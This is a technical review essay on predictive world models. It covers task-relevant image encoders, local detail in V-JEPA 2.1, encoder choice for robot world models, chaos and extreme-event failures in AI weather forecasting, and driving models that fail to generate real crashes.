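
*TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) divides each 64-by-64 image into an 8-by-8 grid of squares. A small network gives each square a weight between 0 and 1, and the encoder receives the image with the low-weight squares dimmed. The decoder has to rebuild only this dimmed image. A penalty on the average weight encourages the network to dim the squares, while an inverse-dynamics term favours squares that reveal the agent's last action.

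On six simulated control tasks with a random video frame behind the agent at every step, TaskSense achieved a mean return of 490, compared with 397 for DreamerV3. On plain backgrounds it did worse, scoring 708 against DreamerV3's 777. Most of that gap came from one task, Walker Run, where it scored 474 against 724. But TaskSense did better on Walker Run with the distracting background (531) than without it, so some of these differences may reflect variation among the five agents Islam and Huber trained for each result.

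This design would be risky in a car because the network computes the weights from the previous latent state, not from the current image. When a child runs out from behind a van, the previous state may not lead the network to brighten that part of the image, and the encoder then receives only a dim trace of the child. The inverse-dynamics term adds to the problem because the child's movement doesn't reveal what the car just did. Islam and Huber acknowledge that their method treats whatever predicts the agent's actions as relevant, and that this can differ from what matters for long-term reward.

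*STARWM* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2026) divides the image's features between two streams. An attention module picks out regions, and their features enter the latent state used for forecasting. The second stream carries features from the rest of the image, which help reconstruct it during training but aren't used in forecasts. The attention module learns from inverse dynamics and from a contrastive term that requires consecutive frames to look more alike than randomly paired ones. Reconstruction errors don't affect which regions it picks.

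In a diagnostic test by Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, a geometric shape appears in front of random video images. The agent's actions change the shape's colour, size and form, but its position is random at every step. DreamerV3 encoded the position almost perfectly, while StarWM discarded most of it. The DreamerV3 result agrees with Pendharkar's finding that reconstruction retains unpredictable features. Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues count StarWM's loss of the position as a success, because nothing in their test depends on it. When the shape followed a predictable path, StarWM retained its position through 15 forecast steps.

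DreamerV3 had a different problem in this test. Its latent state initially held the object's form but had lost much of that information after 15 forecast steps. Reconstruction had stopped the encoder from dropping the form, but the predictor then forecast it incorrectly.

StarWM was less reliable with objects that matter but that the agent doesn't control. A probe recovered the position of a stationary object with an $R^2$ of 0.80 when the background frames were random. With an ordinary video in the background, which is more like footage from a car, $R^2$ fell to 0.13 because the video satisfied the contrastive term equally well.

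Reward prediction helped where rewards were available. In a task with a stationary target and a continuous video background, it raised the mean return from 391 to 789. In a task where the agent must catch a swinging ball in a cup, the return rose from about 100 to about 300, still far below the maximum of 1,000.

StarWM also uses an 8-by-8 attention grid, which its developers say can be too coarse for tiny objects. On a 512-by-320 frame, each cell would cover 2,560 pixels, more than twice the area of the pedestrian in the example above.

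### Local detail in a large video encoder

V-JEPA 2.1, a family of video encoders from Meta, is much larger than the models in these experiments. The biggest version has 2 billion parameters, and its training data include 142 million images and well over a million hours of video. During training, the model predicts the encodings of hidden parts of an image or video, so this is latent prediction, but not strictly from one moment to the next.

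In *V-JEPA 2.1*, Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026) found that local detail was hard to read from the encodings of the previous version, V-JEPA 2. They attributed this to a training loss that counted only the predictions for hidden patches, so the encoding of a visible patch didn't have to describe that patch and the network could use it to summarise the whole scene. Their dense loss also counts visible patches, giving more weight to those near a hidden one.

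To measure the effect, they trained a single linear layer on the frozen features to label the objects in an image, and another to estimate depth. Segmentation overlap is the area shared by the predicted and true regions as a percentage of their combined area, averaged over object classes.

| Model | Segmentation overlap (%) | Depth error (m) | Action recognition (%) | Image classification (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
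| V-JEPA 2 | 22.2 | 0.682 | 72.8 | 82.2 |
| With dense loss | 33.8 | 0.474 | 62.5 | 72.6 |
| With dense loss at several layers | 38.6 | 0.463 | 72.1 | 80.8 |
| V-JEPA 2.1, largest version | 47.9 | 0.307 | 77.7 | 85.5 |

The dense loss alone improved local detail but made the model about 10 percentage points worse at recognising actions and objects. Applying the losses at several layers of the encoder reversed most of this drop. The results in the last row also reflect more varied data, a larger network and higher resolution.

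These results show that latent prediction at scale can leave local detail hard to read, and that a different latent loss can recover much of it without reconstructing pixels. The low scores for V-JEPA 2 don't prove that it dropped the detail, because the probes were linear and could miss detail encoded nonlinearly. Averaging over classes prevents large regions such as sky from dominating the segmentation score. But the test only measures whether a model can locate objects, so a model could find every traffic light without distinguishing red from green.

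The benefit for action is less certain. With V-JEPA 2, a real robot arm grasped a cup in six of ten tasks. With V-JEPA 2.1, it succeeded in seven, or eight when it planned further ahead. The arm's success at reaching and at pick-and-place didn't change.

Mur-Labadia and colleagues also tested whether the features help predict what a person wearing a camera will do next. In a comparison of models with 1 billion parameters, the score for predicting which object the person would touch, how and when rose from 6.02 to 6.75. The score on a kitchen test of predicting only the next action fell from 39.7 to 38.4. Local detail seems to help most when the forecast must include a place and a time.

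### Image quality and robot control

In *Reconstruction or Semantics?*, Nilaksh, Jha and colleagues (2026) compared large encoders of both kinds as the basis for a robot world model. They froze each encoder and trained the same type of diffusion model on about 60,000 recordings of a robot arm to forecast that encoder's latent states. Three of the six encoders learned mainly by reconstructing images: a standard variational autoencoder (VAE), a variant called VA-VAE, and Nvidia's Cosmos. The other three were V-JEPA 2.1; Web-DINO, which learned from unlabeled images; and SigLIP 2, which learned from images paired with text.

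The policy success results come from OpenVLA, a robot-control model that attempted 20 tasks eight times each inside the generated video. An attempt counted as a success if two vision-language models both classified it as successful. Frame similarity in the table compares the structure of generated and real frames. Image distance compares their overall statistics, and lower is better.

| Encoder | Frame similarity, small model | Image distance, small model | Image distance, large model | Policy success, small model (%) |
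|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.688 | 17.4 | 5.4 | 16.9 |
| VA-VAE | 0.633 | 15.5 | not reported | 17.5 |
| Cosmos | 0.608 | 16.9 | 9.2 | 24.4 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 0.725 | 6.8 | 6.9 | 34.4 |
| Web-DINO | 0.722 | 7.6 | 6.9 | 21.2 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.713 | 7.9 | 7.6 | 32.5 |

With a small forecasting model, the encoders that don't reconstruct pixels scored better even on these two measures of image quality. With a large one, the VAE had the lowest image distance, and the gaps in policy success narrowed. The two groups also overlap in policy success, since Web-DINO did slightly worse than Cosmos.

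Policy success is also a questionable measure for safety. It was measured without real robots, and a world model that always showed the task succeeding would get a perfect score. A second test avoids this problem. Nilaksh and colleagues used a planner to search for the actions whose predicted latent states best matched the outcomes of real four-step movements. The search started from the correct actions, so the error measures how far each model moved the search away from them. V-JEPA 2.1 had the lowest error, at 0.42, compared with 0.61 for the VAE and 0.66 for Cosmos.

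The models also made different mistakes. Those built on the VAE and Cosmos tended to get objects wrong, for example by hallucinating a basket or a towel. Those built on encoders that don't reconstruct pixels tended to get geometry and contact wrong. For example, the model built on V-JEPA 2.1 didn't open a drawer far enough. With every encoder, the models predicted the stationary parts of the scene more accurately than the details of the manipulation. A self-driving car that misidentifies an object or misjudges its position can cause a fatal crash.

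These differences should not be credited to the training objective alone. In this study, V-JEPA 2.1, Web-DINO and SigLIP 2 each have at least 300 million parameters, about nine times as many as the VAE or Cosmos, and they learned from different data. The study is stronger evidence for choosing such encoders for robot control than for the general claim that reconstruction loses useful information.

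Nilaksh and colleagues also encoded and decoded real frames without forecasting, to separate what the encoder and decoder lose from what the forecast loses. This applies the proposal in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* to use reconstruction as a check on compression. For a driving model, the check would need a separate score for the pixels of pedestrians and lights, because the average over the frame would hardly change if the reconstruction left one out.

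### From small experiments to large encoders

Large encoders differ from the small models of earlier experiments in two ways that should make it easier to retain a feature. The first is that they have more space to describe each frame. In the robot study, V-JEPA 2.1 describes a 256-by-256 frame with 256 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, or 262,144 numbers in total. That is more than the 196,608 colour values in the image, whereas LeWorldModel has only 192 numbers for an entire frame. Features therefore compete much less for room. Still, Pendharkar's models lost the patch even with about seven latent numbers per pixel, so space alone isn't enough to ensure that a model retains a feature.

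The robot world models also differ in that they keep the encoder frozen, so training the predictor can't remove an unpredictable feature from the target. If the encoder represents the colour of a light, the colour stays in the target, and the training loss penalises a predictor that ignores it. The encoder can only have dropped features during its original training.

The dense loss might also help preserve unpredictable cues in that original training. The patch containing a visible light is part of the input, so the model no longer has to guess the light's colour from its surroundings. But the targets still come from a slowly updated copy of the encoder, so they don't have to include the colour.

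The measurements above test object classes, depth, human actions and the motion of a robot arm. Most of these are either visible for a long time or closely tied to what happens next. None of the measurements isolates a cue that is relevant but unpredictable, so an encoder could score well on all of them and still lose a signal like Pendharkar's patch.

A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could render pairs of street scenes that differ only in the colour of a traffic light or the direction of a cyclist's gaze, then check whether a probe can detect the difference from the model's frozen features. The most informative scenes would have lights only a few pixels across and no cross traffic or waiting cyclist from which a probe could infer the colour.

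## Chaotic dynamics and the record of AI weather forecasts

AI weather models are predictive world models with a long public record. They take in the state of the atmosphere, predict its state some hours later, and use each prediction as input for the next to forecast further ahead. Their forecasts can be checked against the actual weather every day. But the atmosphere is chaotic, so a model can miss a storm for reasons unrelated to its encoder or training data.

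### How errors grow

If errors in a chaotic system double every 1.5 days, a starting error $e_0$ becomes

$$e(t) = e_0\,2^{t/1.5}$$

after $t$ days. Measuring the starting state ten times more accurately delays the moment when the error reaches any given size by $1.5\log_2 10 \approx 5$ days. The next tenfold improvement buys only another five days. To extend a useful forecast from 10 days to 40, the measurements would have to be a million times better.

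In the real atmosphere, the smallest errors grow fastest, so reducing the initial error extends a forecast by less than this formula implies. If the first tenfold reduction adds five days, the second adds 2.5, and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain can never exceed 10 days. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reserves the name "butterfly effect" for this faster growth of smaller errors, which limits how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather.

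### What survives chaos

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of AI alignment, argues that this loss of detail is the reason useful summaries of the world exist. Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* compares physical processes to the game in which players whisper a message down a line. Write $M_0$ for the original message and $M_n$ for the version after $n$ whispers. Each whisper can only lower the mutual information between $M_0$ and $M_n$, which can't fall below zero, so it must approach some limit. Near that limit, each step passes on almost everything that is left. Wentworth then proves that a step passes on information perfectly only if a deterministic constraint carries it, meaning that some functions $f$ and $g$ satisfy

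$$f(M_n) = g(M_{n+1})$$

with probability 1. In a sealed box of gas, the energy, the volume and the number of molecules meet this condition. Collisions scramble everything else, so a long-range forecast needs only those three numbers. (Information can also survive in many noisy copies, because averaging the copies cancels the noise.)

Wentworth calls such summaries abstractions. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that most human concepts are abstractions in this sense, and that many different kinds of mind would arrive at roughly the same ones. If so, a model trained to predict far ahead should drop mostly the same details that people do, which would strengthen LeCun's argument from the ideal gas law.

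People disagree about how much the theorem proves. One reader commented under the post that the mathematics is nearly a tautology, since information can't keep decreasing forever, and that it gives no general way to find the conserved quantities. *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research* praises Wentworth's intuitions but describes his technical ideas as unimpressive.

A bigger problem for safety, even if the theorem is as strong as Wentworth thinks, is that harm can depend on exactly the details that chaos makes unpredictable. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) searched for small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. With the right changes, their weather model produced a storm with a track like that of Hurricane Sandy, which turned west in 2012 and struck the US East Coast. The altered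 storm's central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. They found similar changes for four other Atlantic hurricanes.

Chaos amplifies small details until they determine which coast a hurricane hits, and forecasters can't measure those details well enough to predict where it will land. A summary such as the number of hurricanes in a season may be quite predictable, but it won't help a town decide whether to evacuate. The town needs a probability for each outcome, but many weather models produce only a single forecast.

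### One storm, two towns

Suppose a storm with winds of 60 metres a second is equally likely to hit either of two towns, and the other town will have a wind of 10. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average at each town:

$$0.5\times 60 + 0.5\times 10 = 35.$$

A forecast of 35 metres a second at both towns is wrong by 25 at each wherever the storm goes, so its mean squared error is 625. A forecast that puts the storm at one particular town is perfect half the time and wrong by 50 at both towns the other half, which gives 1,250. Training on squared error therefore favours predicting two moderate storms, even though the only possible outcomes are a severe storm at one town or the other. Wind pressure on a wall grows with the square of wind speed, so a town that prepares for 35 metres a second is prepared for about a third of the load it would face if the storm hit.

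If the storm is equally likely to hit any of three towns, the average wind speed at each falls to 27 m/s, which is below hurricane force (about 33 m/s). Minimising absolute error removes the storm from the forecast entirely, because the best forecast is then the median, which is 10 m/s at every town. Pangu-Weather, one of the best-known AI weather models, was trained to minimise absolute error.

The network in this example may have encoded everything and calculated the probabilities correctly. The error comes from reducing several possible futures to one number, so a better encoder wouldn't fix it.

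Sampling avoids this. If a model draws 50 possible futures, about 25 will have the storm at the first town and 25 at the second. Forecasters call such a set an ensemble, and often score it with the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \mathbb{E}|X-y| - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|.$$

Here $y$ is what happened, $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the ensemble, and lower scores are better. The first term penalises distance from the outcome, and the second gives credit for spread. At either town, the ensemble scores $25 - 12.5 = 12.5$ whichever outcome occurs, while a forecast of 35 in every draw scores 25. Training a model on this score therefore favours keeping both futures in the forecast.

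### The missing butterfly effect

In 2023 the meteorologists Tobias Selz and George Craig tested whether an AI model reproduces the butterfly effect. They started Pangu-Weather from almost identical states and found that the tiny differences didn't grow rapidly, whereas they do in physics-based simulations. Hassanzadeh and colleagues confirmed the result. They also report that a 2026 follow-up by Selz and Craig found the same problem in models of very different designs, including GenCast. GenCast samples its forecasts rather than averaging over possible outcomes, so averaging can't be the whole explanation.

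Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the gap to training data that leave out fast, small-scale processes. They tested this on Lorenz 96, a toy atmosphere in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. They trained 12 networks with the same architecture and squared-error loss, some to predict forward in time and some backward. The training data differed in whether they included the fast variables and in the time between snapshots. Networks trained on widely spaced snapshots of the slow variables forecast those variables well but had no butterfly effect. In networks trained on complete data, tiny errors grew rapidly, and the forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

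Pangu-Weather shows a similar trade-off. Its developers released four versions, which forecast the weather in steps of 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. In the one-hour version, tiny errors grew much faster, and forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days. Some of that drop may simply come from the model's own mistakes compounding, since the one-hour version feeds its output back 24 times as often.

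These results are good evidence for LeCun's view that leaving out detail can improve a forecast of the broad pattern. But leaving it out will also make the model overconfident if its starting data ever become very precise. For larger starting errors, Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that AI and physics-based forecasts spread apart at similar rates, so the defect probably matters less at present than its name suggests.

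*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined four models that sample their forecasts, all started from the same day in June 2021. Errors spread from smaller to larger scales in all four, as they should. At scales of about 400 km, three of the models began with as much spread as a physics-based ensemble, so there was little growth to observe. The fourth, NeuralGCM, began with less than a tenth as much and didn't catch up.

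### Cyclones withheld from training

A model may also fail on an extreme event because the training data contained nothing similar. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A gray swan is a physically possible event so rare that the training data contain no example of it.

Sun and colleagues used FourCastNet, an AI model that learns from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. From the data for 1979 to 2015, they removed every sample in which sea-level pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa. This removed cyclones of roughly Category 3 and above, and a quarter of the data with them. For a control set, they removed the same number of samples at random but kept the strong cyclones. For two more sets, they removed strong cyclones only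 from the Western Pacific or only from the North Atlantic. They trained five models on each of these four sets and five on the full data.

The test used 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, whose pressure fell below 970 hPa. Models trained on the full set or the control set forecast their intensification fairly well, although the predicted storms were somewhat too weak. In models trained without strong cyclones, the predicted pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When these models started from a storm already stronger than any in their training data, they predicted it would weaken. Someone relying on such a forecast would mistake a devastating hurricane for a moderate one.

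The models trained without strong cyclones were about as accurate as the others on storm tracks and global weather, so the usual average scores would not have exposed the problem. The control set rules out the smaller amount of data as the cause. Limits of predictability can't explain the difference either, because other models forecast the same storms much better from the same starting data. But the forecasts alone don't show whether the network failed to encode the storm's strength or encoded it and then predicted the wrong change. Probing the network's internal state would help distinguish these possibilities.

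More encouragingly, models trained without one ocean basin's strong cyclones still predicted that storms there would intensify. For 3 of 13 storms in the Western Pacific, they matched models trained on the full dataset. Training on equally low-pressure storms outside the tropics didn't help, probably because different physical processes drive them. A model can therefore cope with an event that is new to a region if it has trained on similar dynamics elsewhere.

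### The dispute over record-breaking weather

Unlike Sun and colleagues, who created a gap in the data on purpose, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) looked for the effects of gaps that already exist. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, first posted in 2025, they tested the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi against HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

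An event counted as a record if it was more extreme than anything in the same grid cell and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though one heatwave can set records in many neighbouring cells. The AI models mostly beat HRES across all weather, but HRES had smaller errors on the records at nearly every forecast range. The AI models predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if their output had a soft cap. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

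*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, October 2026) and *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, October 2026) dispute that conclusion. Both point out that the three AI models produce something close to an average of possible futures, while HRES simulates a single future, which can reach an extreme.

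Selecting cases by their outcome makes the average look even worse. In the two-town example, a forecast of 35 is correct on average across both towns, but in a test that counts only the town the storm hit, it is 25 too low. For a storm of 80, the average is 45 and the shortfall is 35. The underprediction grows with the severity of the storm, even though the forecast uses the correct odds.

This considerably weakens the evidence for a soft cap but doesn't invalidate the whole study. Zhang and colleagues also selected cases by forecast instead of outcome, and HRES still did better. When Van Velthoven and colleagues reran the comparison for 2020, the ranking for temperature depended on which dataset they treated as the truth. For wind, HRES had smaller errors on observed records with every combination of datasets. Physics World reports that the original team is now evaluating models that produce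 probabilities.

### How far sampling repairs the forecasts

GenCast is a diffusion model that generates each possible future from the two most recent states of the atmosphere. Its successor, WeatherNext 2, also known as FGN, combines four separately trained networks and randomly perturbs them to produce more futures. FGN is trained to minimise the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).

Wessel and colleagues tested GenCast and WeatherNext 2 on heat over land in 2022. Depending on the forecast range, 39% to 45% of record temperatures were higher than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 11% to 21% for GenCast and 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical adjustment cut the physics-based ensemble's share to between 9% and 16%, but the AI models still scored better than the adjusted ensemble on the probability of a record.

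The forecasts look worse when compared with readings from 5,778 weather stations. About half of the station records lay above every AI forecast, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based ensemble. Some of these misses probably reflect local conditions that a grid cell averages away, but they still matter because people experience the local temperature.

Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four sampling models with the same physics-based system, using a version of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) that counts only values beyond the old record. Two days ahead, the AI models scored 18% to 34% better on heat and 34% to 41% better on cold. Ten days ahead, the advantage shrank to 2% to 10% on heat and 9% to 17% on cold. On wind two days ahead, three of the models scored 16% to 19% better, but a small version of GenCast scored 29% worse.

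Their most impressive figure is also the least certain. For heat that exceeded the old record by at least two standard deviations of the local yearly extremes, the two-day advantage rose to between 55% and 62%, but only 28 such cases occurred, counting each grid cell and time separately. Nearly all the improvement came from fewer false alarms. That is valuable, but three of the four models did worse than the physics-based ensemble on the 28 cases themselves.

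The results also depend on the choice of reference data. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the European Centre's operational data, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The two AI models lost much of their advantage when evaluated against ERA5.

Sampling corrects errors in a tropical cyclone's predicted location much better than errors in its predicted strength. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) studied 178 tropical cyclones in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*. For Typhoon Bualoi in 2025, as in the two-town example, the physics-based ensemble's predicted positions split into distinct clusters, and the average position fell in none of them. Across 41 storms from that year, FGN assigned a higher probability density than the physics-based ensemble to the storms' actual positions about 90% of the time.

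Yet both FGN and GenCast predicted peak winds that were too weak for much of the forecast. Both models were trained first on ERA5, which understates the strongest cyclone winds, and then on operational data with stronger ones, but their predictions remained closer to ERA5. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the early training data had a lasting effect. Although sampling can restore variety that averaging removed, it can't correct for winds that the data understate.

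### Telling the causes apart

A forecaster can use the sampled futures to work out why a model failed to warn a town:

| Cause | What the sampled futures look like | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of predictability | Storms of the right strength in several places, each hit about as often as forecast | Better measurements, up to a point |
| Averaging by the loss | Strong storms in individual samples but not in their average | Using the samples, or training on a score such as CRPS |
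| Missing or understated extremes | No sample strong enough, even when the forecast starts from a strong storm | Training data with realistic extremes |

The first diagnosis requires many forecasts, because a single storm can't show whether a 50% probability was right. The causes can also occur together. For example, a model may average over two towns and have too little data on storms of that strength.

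The good results on record heat are consistent with the failures on withheld cyclones. As Van Velthoven and colleagues note, a local record may resemble weather that a global model has trained on elsewhere. Sun and colleagues removed strong tropical cyclones from the training data for every region, so their model had no examples from elsewhere to learn from.

Several groups propose filling such gaps with simulations. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), where the record-breaking comparison's first author works, suggests adding simulated extremes to the training data, along with methods from extreme value statistics and hybrids of AI and physics. *NWP-based deep learning for tropical cyclone intensity prediction* (2025) trains on detailed physics-based simulations, on the grounds that a global model's loss emphasises the large-scale state over rare local events. Hakim and Agrawal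 suggest their altered hurricanes as another source of training data.

The transfer between ocean basins is a reason to expect training on simulated storms to work when those storms have the right dynamics. The same approach is harder for driving, where recordings contain very few accidents. Meteorologists can simulate an unseen hurricane from the equations of fluid motion, but a simulated collision also depends on assumptions about what the people involved would do.

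## Driving world models tested on real accidents

Recordings of ordinary driving contain plenty of dangerous situations but almost no crashes, because somebody nearly always brakes or swerves in time. In November 2026, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison gave two driving models trained on such recordings images from half a second before real accidents. In about nine cases out of ten, the models generated a video in which the accident didn't happen.

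### Why recorded danger ends safely

Crashes are rare on public roads, and staging them in large numbers would be unacceptably risky. The drivers and safety operators who record driving data also resolve most conflicts before they get worse, so the risky situations in the logs almost always end well. The Wisconsin team's paper, *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), calls this survivorship bias, because a model learns what follows danger only from encounters that everyone survived.

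Suppose a driving log contains 10,000 sharp cut-ins, and the driver behind brakes in time every time. A model trained on this log could learn that braking prevents a collision, or that cut-ins are harmless. Both fit the log equally well because it has no case of a driver who failed to brake. But they lead to opposite forecasts when a planner considers keeping the same speed. Adding another 100,000 cut-ins in which the driver brakes in time wouldn't show which is correct.

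### The test on 100 crashes

The Wisconsin team took 100 videos from MM-AU, a collection of dashcam accident footage, all from cars that were involved in the crash. They started forecasts about 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 seconds before impact. Each model received one image and the path the camera car actually took, but no information about what other road users would do next. It then generated 25 frames covering about four seconds. Reviewers recorded whether each generated video showed a collision, without knowing which model had produced it.

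The two models, Vista and GEM, generate video by diffusion. They produced the crash more often when the forecast started closer to it, but even when it started half a second before the crash, Vista did so in only 9% of the 100 scenes and GEM in 12%. A model the team had trained on accidents did so in 86%. The 95% confidence intervals are about 7% to 20% for GEM and 78% to 92% for the new model, so chance can't explain the gap.

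Two seconds before impact, a forecast without a crash may be reasonable, because the other driver could still react. Such a forecast is much harder to justify at half a second, when a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour is only 7 metres from the point of impact. But a single image doesn't show how fast the other vehicle is moving, so even an ideal model would get some scenes wrong.

The researchers also sorted the crash-free videos at half a second by why no crash happened. With both models, the most common reason was that the camera car left the path it had been given, for example by slowing down or stopping. In another large group, the gap never closed because the other vehicle moved in step with the camera car or the whole scene froze or degraded. These two groups made up nearly two-thirds of the 100 scenes for each model. In the remaining crash-free videos, the other road user changed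 course or speed, or disappeared.

In one scene, a van crosses in front of the car and the real video ends in a side collision. In Vista's generated video, the van vanishes, while in GEM's the car stops. In another real video, the car runs into the back of the vehicle ahead. In Vista's version, the distance between them stays constant, and in GEM's the vehicle ahead accelerates away.

If a model had learned from the cut-ins that they always come with braking, we would expect its generated car to brake even when instructed to keep going. But Vista also follows instructions imprecisely when there is no danger. In *ReSim*, Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025) measured how far the motion in generated videos strayed from the requested path on ordinary recorded drives, and Vista's error was more than twice that of their own model. Some of the missing crashes may therefore occur because Vista follows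 the requested path poorly. The frozen or degraded scenes may partly result from unfamiliar dashcam footage, but neither problem explains why a van would vanish.

### Training on accidents

The Wisconsin team built its model, which it calls a neutral world model, from Stable Video Diffusion, a general model that turns an image into a video. The training data combine 7,700 clips from nuScenes, a standard dataset of routine urban driving, with 7,939 clips from MM-AU, of which 6,194 show crashes. Because most driving is straight ahead, the team repeated each clip of a turn five times. After that, crashes made up 41% of the training samples.

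Training has two stages. The first adapts the video network to this mixture using the ordinary loss. The second freezes that network and trains an add-on that takes in the car's intended path and, when available, boxes marking where other road users will be in each frame.

The second stage also changes the loss. An ordinary average over the frame gives little weight to a small pedestrian, so the team multiplies the squared error at each position in the encoded video by

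$$W = 1 + q_t\,\bar{A}.$$

To compute $\bar{A}$, the training program draws the boxes as a mask, encodes the mask and a blank image with the same encoder, and takes the squared difference between the two encodings, rescaled to a standard size. This difference is large around road users and close to zero elsewhere, so road users get a higher weight while the background keeps its ordinary weight of 1. The switch $q_t$ is 1 if frame $t$ has boxes and 0 if it doesn't.

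### False alarms and near misses

A model trained on so many crashes might also generate them in ordinary driving. On 50 uneventful clips from MM-AU, the new model generated a collision in four (8%), while Vista and GEM each did so in one (2%). On 100 clips from nuScenes, no model generated a collision in more than one. This is good evidence that the new model doesn't simply associate the look of dashcam footage with crashes, but the rates would still be too high for a car to act on every alarm. An hour of driving contains 900 four-second periods, so even a 1% rate would mean nine false alarms an hour.

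The uneventful clips also come from before anything has started to go wrong, so the comparison leaves out near misses. Half a second before the critical moment, a near miss can look almost identical to a crash. A model that generated a collision whenever another vehicle was very close might do well on both sets of clips, and detecting this error would require testing it on near misses.

The share of crashes in training makes this a serious concern. Suppose a certain view of an approaching car is 1,000 times as common in clips that end in a crash as in clips that don't. In a training set with 41% crashes, the odds that a clip with this view ends in a crash are about 700 to 1 in favour. On the road, if only one clip in 100,000 ends in a crash, the odds are about 100 to 1 against. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, note that oversampling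 rare events requires recalibrating the probabilities afterwards. The Wisconsin model generates only one video for each input, so it gives no probability to recalibrate. Estimating one by generating many videos would be slow, since each takes about 23 seconds on one graphics processor.

The 86% may also be too high, because the path given to the models could reveal the crash. The path gives the car's positions roughly 0.8, 1.7, 2.5 and 3.3 seconds into the forecast. When the forecast starts half a second before impact, all four positions are from after the impact. A car that has just hit something may stop abruptly or get pushed sideways, and a model trained on thousands of crashes could learn to recognise that pattern. Vista and GEM received the same positions but hadn't trained on these accidents. Repeating the test with the path the car would have followed without an impact would show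 how much the path affects the result.

### Choosing between two actions

That clue is absent when the model has to compare plans, because a plan doesn't include the effects of a crash. The Wisconsin team used its model to generate one video for each of two possible paths and gave each video a reward:

$$R = S\cdot\frac{5\,T + 5\,P + 2\,C}{12}.$$

$S$ drops from 1 to at most 0.5 if the video shows another road user within half a metre of the car, and the earlier this happens, the lower it drops. $T$ depends on how soon another road user comes within a metre, $P$ measures appropriate progress, and $C$ measures comfort. To decide what progress is appropriate, the system first generates a video in which the car carries on as before. If that video shows a conflict, $P$ rewards slowing down; otherwise it rewards moving forward. A model that misses the conflict therefore gets both the safety terms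 and the progress term wrong.

The first trial used 200 scenes from NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned paths on recorded drives. In each scene, one of two driving systems had proposed a good path and the other a bad one. The paths chosen with Vista's videos averaged 0.637, compared with 0.783 for the new model and 0.959 for always choosing the better path. Choosing at random would have averaged between 0.48 and 0.58. These averages imply that the better path was chosen about four times in five with the new model and about three times in five with Vista.

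In the second trial, someone pulled a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart across the path of a research van, in some runs from behind a parked vehicle. A human drove the van at 2 to 4 metres a second while its camera recorded. Afterwards, the models chose between driving on and braking at ten moments in each of six runs. A choice counted as correct if it matched what the driver had done.

Before the dummy started to cross, Vista was right every time and the new model was right 90% of the time. The new model's three errors all came at the last moment before the dummy set off, when it braked too early. Once the dummy was crossing, the new model braked every time, but Vista braked in only 30% of cases. In one example, Vista's video kept the dummy at a constant distance while the van moved forward.

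These results make it much more plausible that better forecasts of danger lead to better choices. But the 60 decisions come from only six short runs at low speed, and the model never controlled the van. The trial also did not compare the model with an ordinary emergency braking system, which might have detected the dummy without generating any video.

### Was it the data or the loss?

The new model differs from Vista and GEM in both its training data and its loss, so the crash test doesn't show which change helped. The Wisconsin team trained a version without the extra weight on road users, but compared the two versions only on how well generated road users followed prescribed boxes. They followed the boxes better with the weighted loss, especially pedestrians. The team didn't report how often the unweighted version generated a real crash.

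The training details suggest that the data mattered more than the weighted loss. The extra weight applies only to frames with boxes, and the crash test provided no boxes. The video network learned from accident footage in the first stage, before the weighted loss was introduced. The weighted loss could still have helped indirectly by changing the add-on network, which the crash test also used.

The new model also amplifies the difference between its own prediction and that of the original Stable Video Diffusion when it generates a video, by a factor that grows from 1 to 9 over the clip. This could strengthen any tendency to produce crashes. A cleaner experiment would train the same model with and without the crash clips and keep everything else fixed.

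Training did not change Stable Video Diffusion's image encoder. If the new model really forecasts crashes from the starting image, the encoder had already captured the necessary information, and the rest of the network was trained to use it. The failure would then be mis-forecasting. Nobody has probed Vista or GEM to check whether the same is true of them.

In *AD-R1*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2025) come closer to separating the effects of training data from those of model design. Their model predicts which small blocks of a three-dimensional grid will be occupied, and by what. They found that standard models of this kind might predict that a pedestrian will vanish when given a path toward them, or that grass will become asphalt when given a path onto a lawn. They call this optimistic bias.

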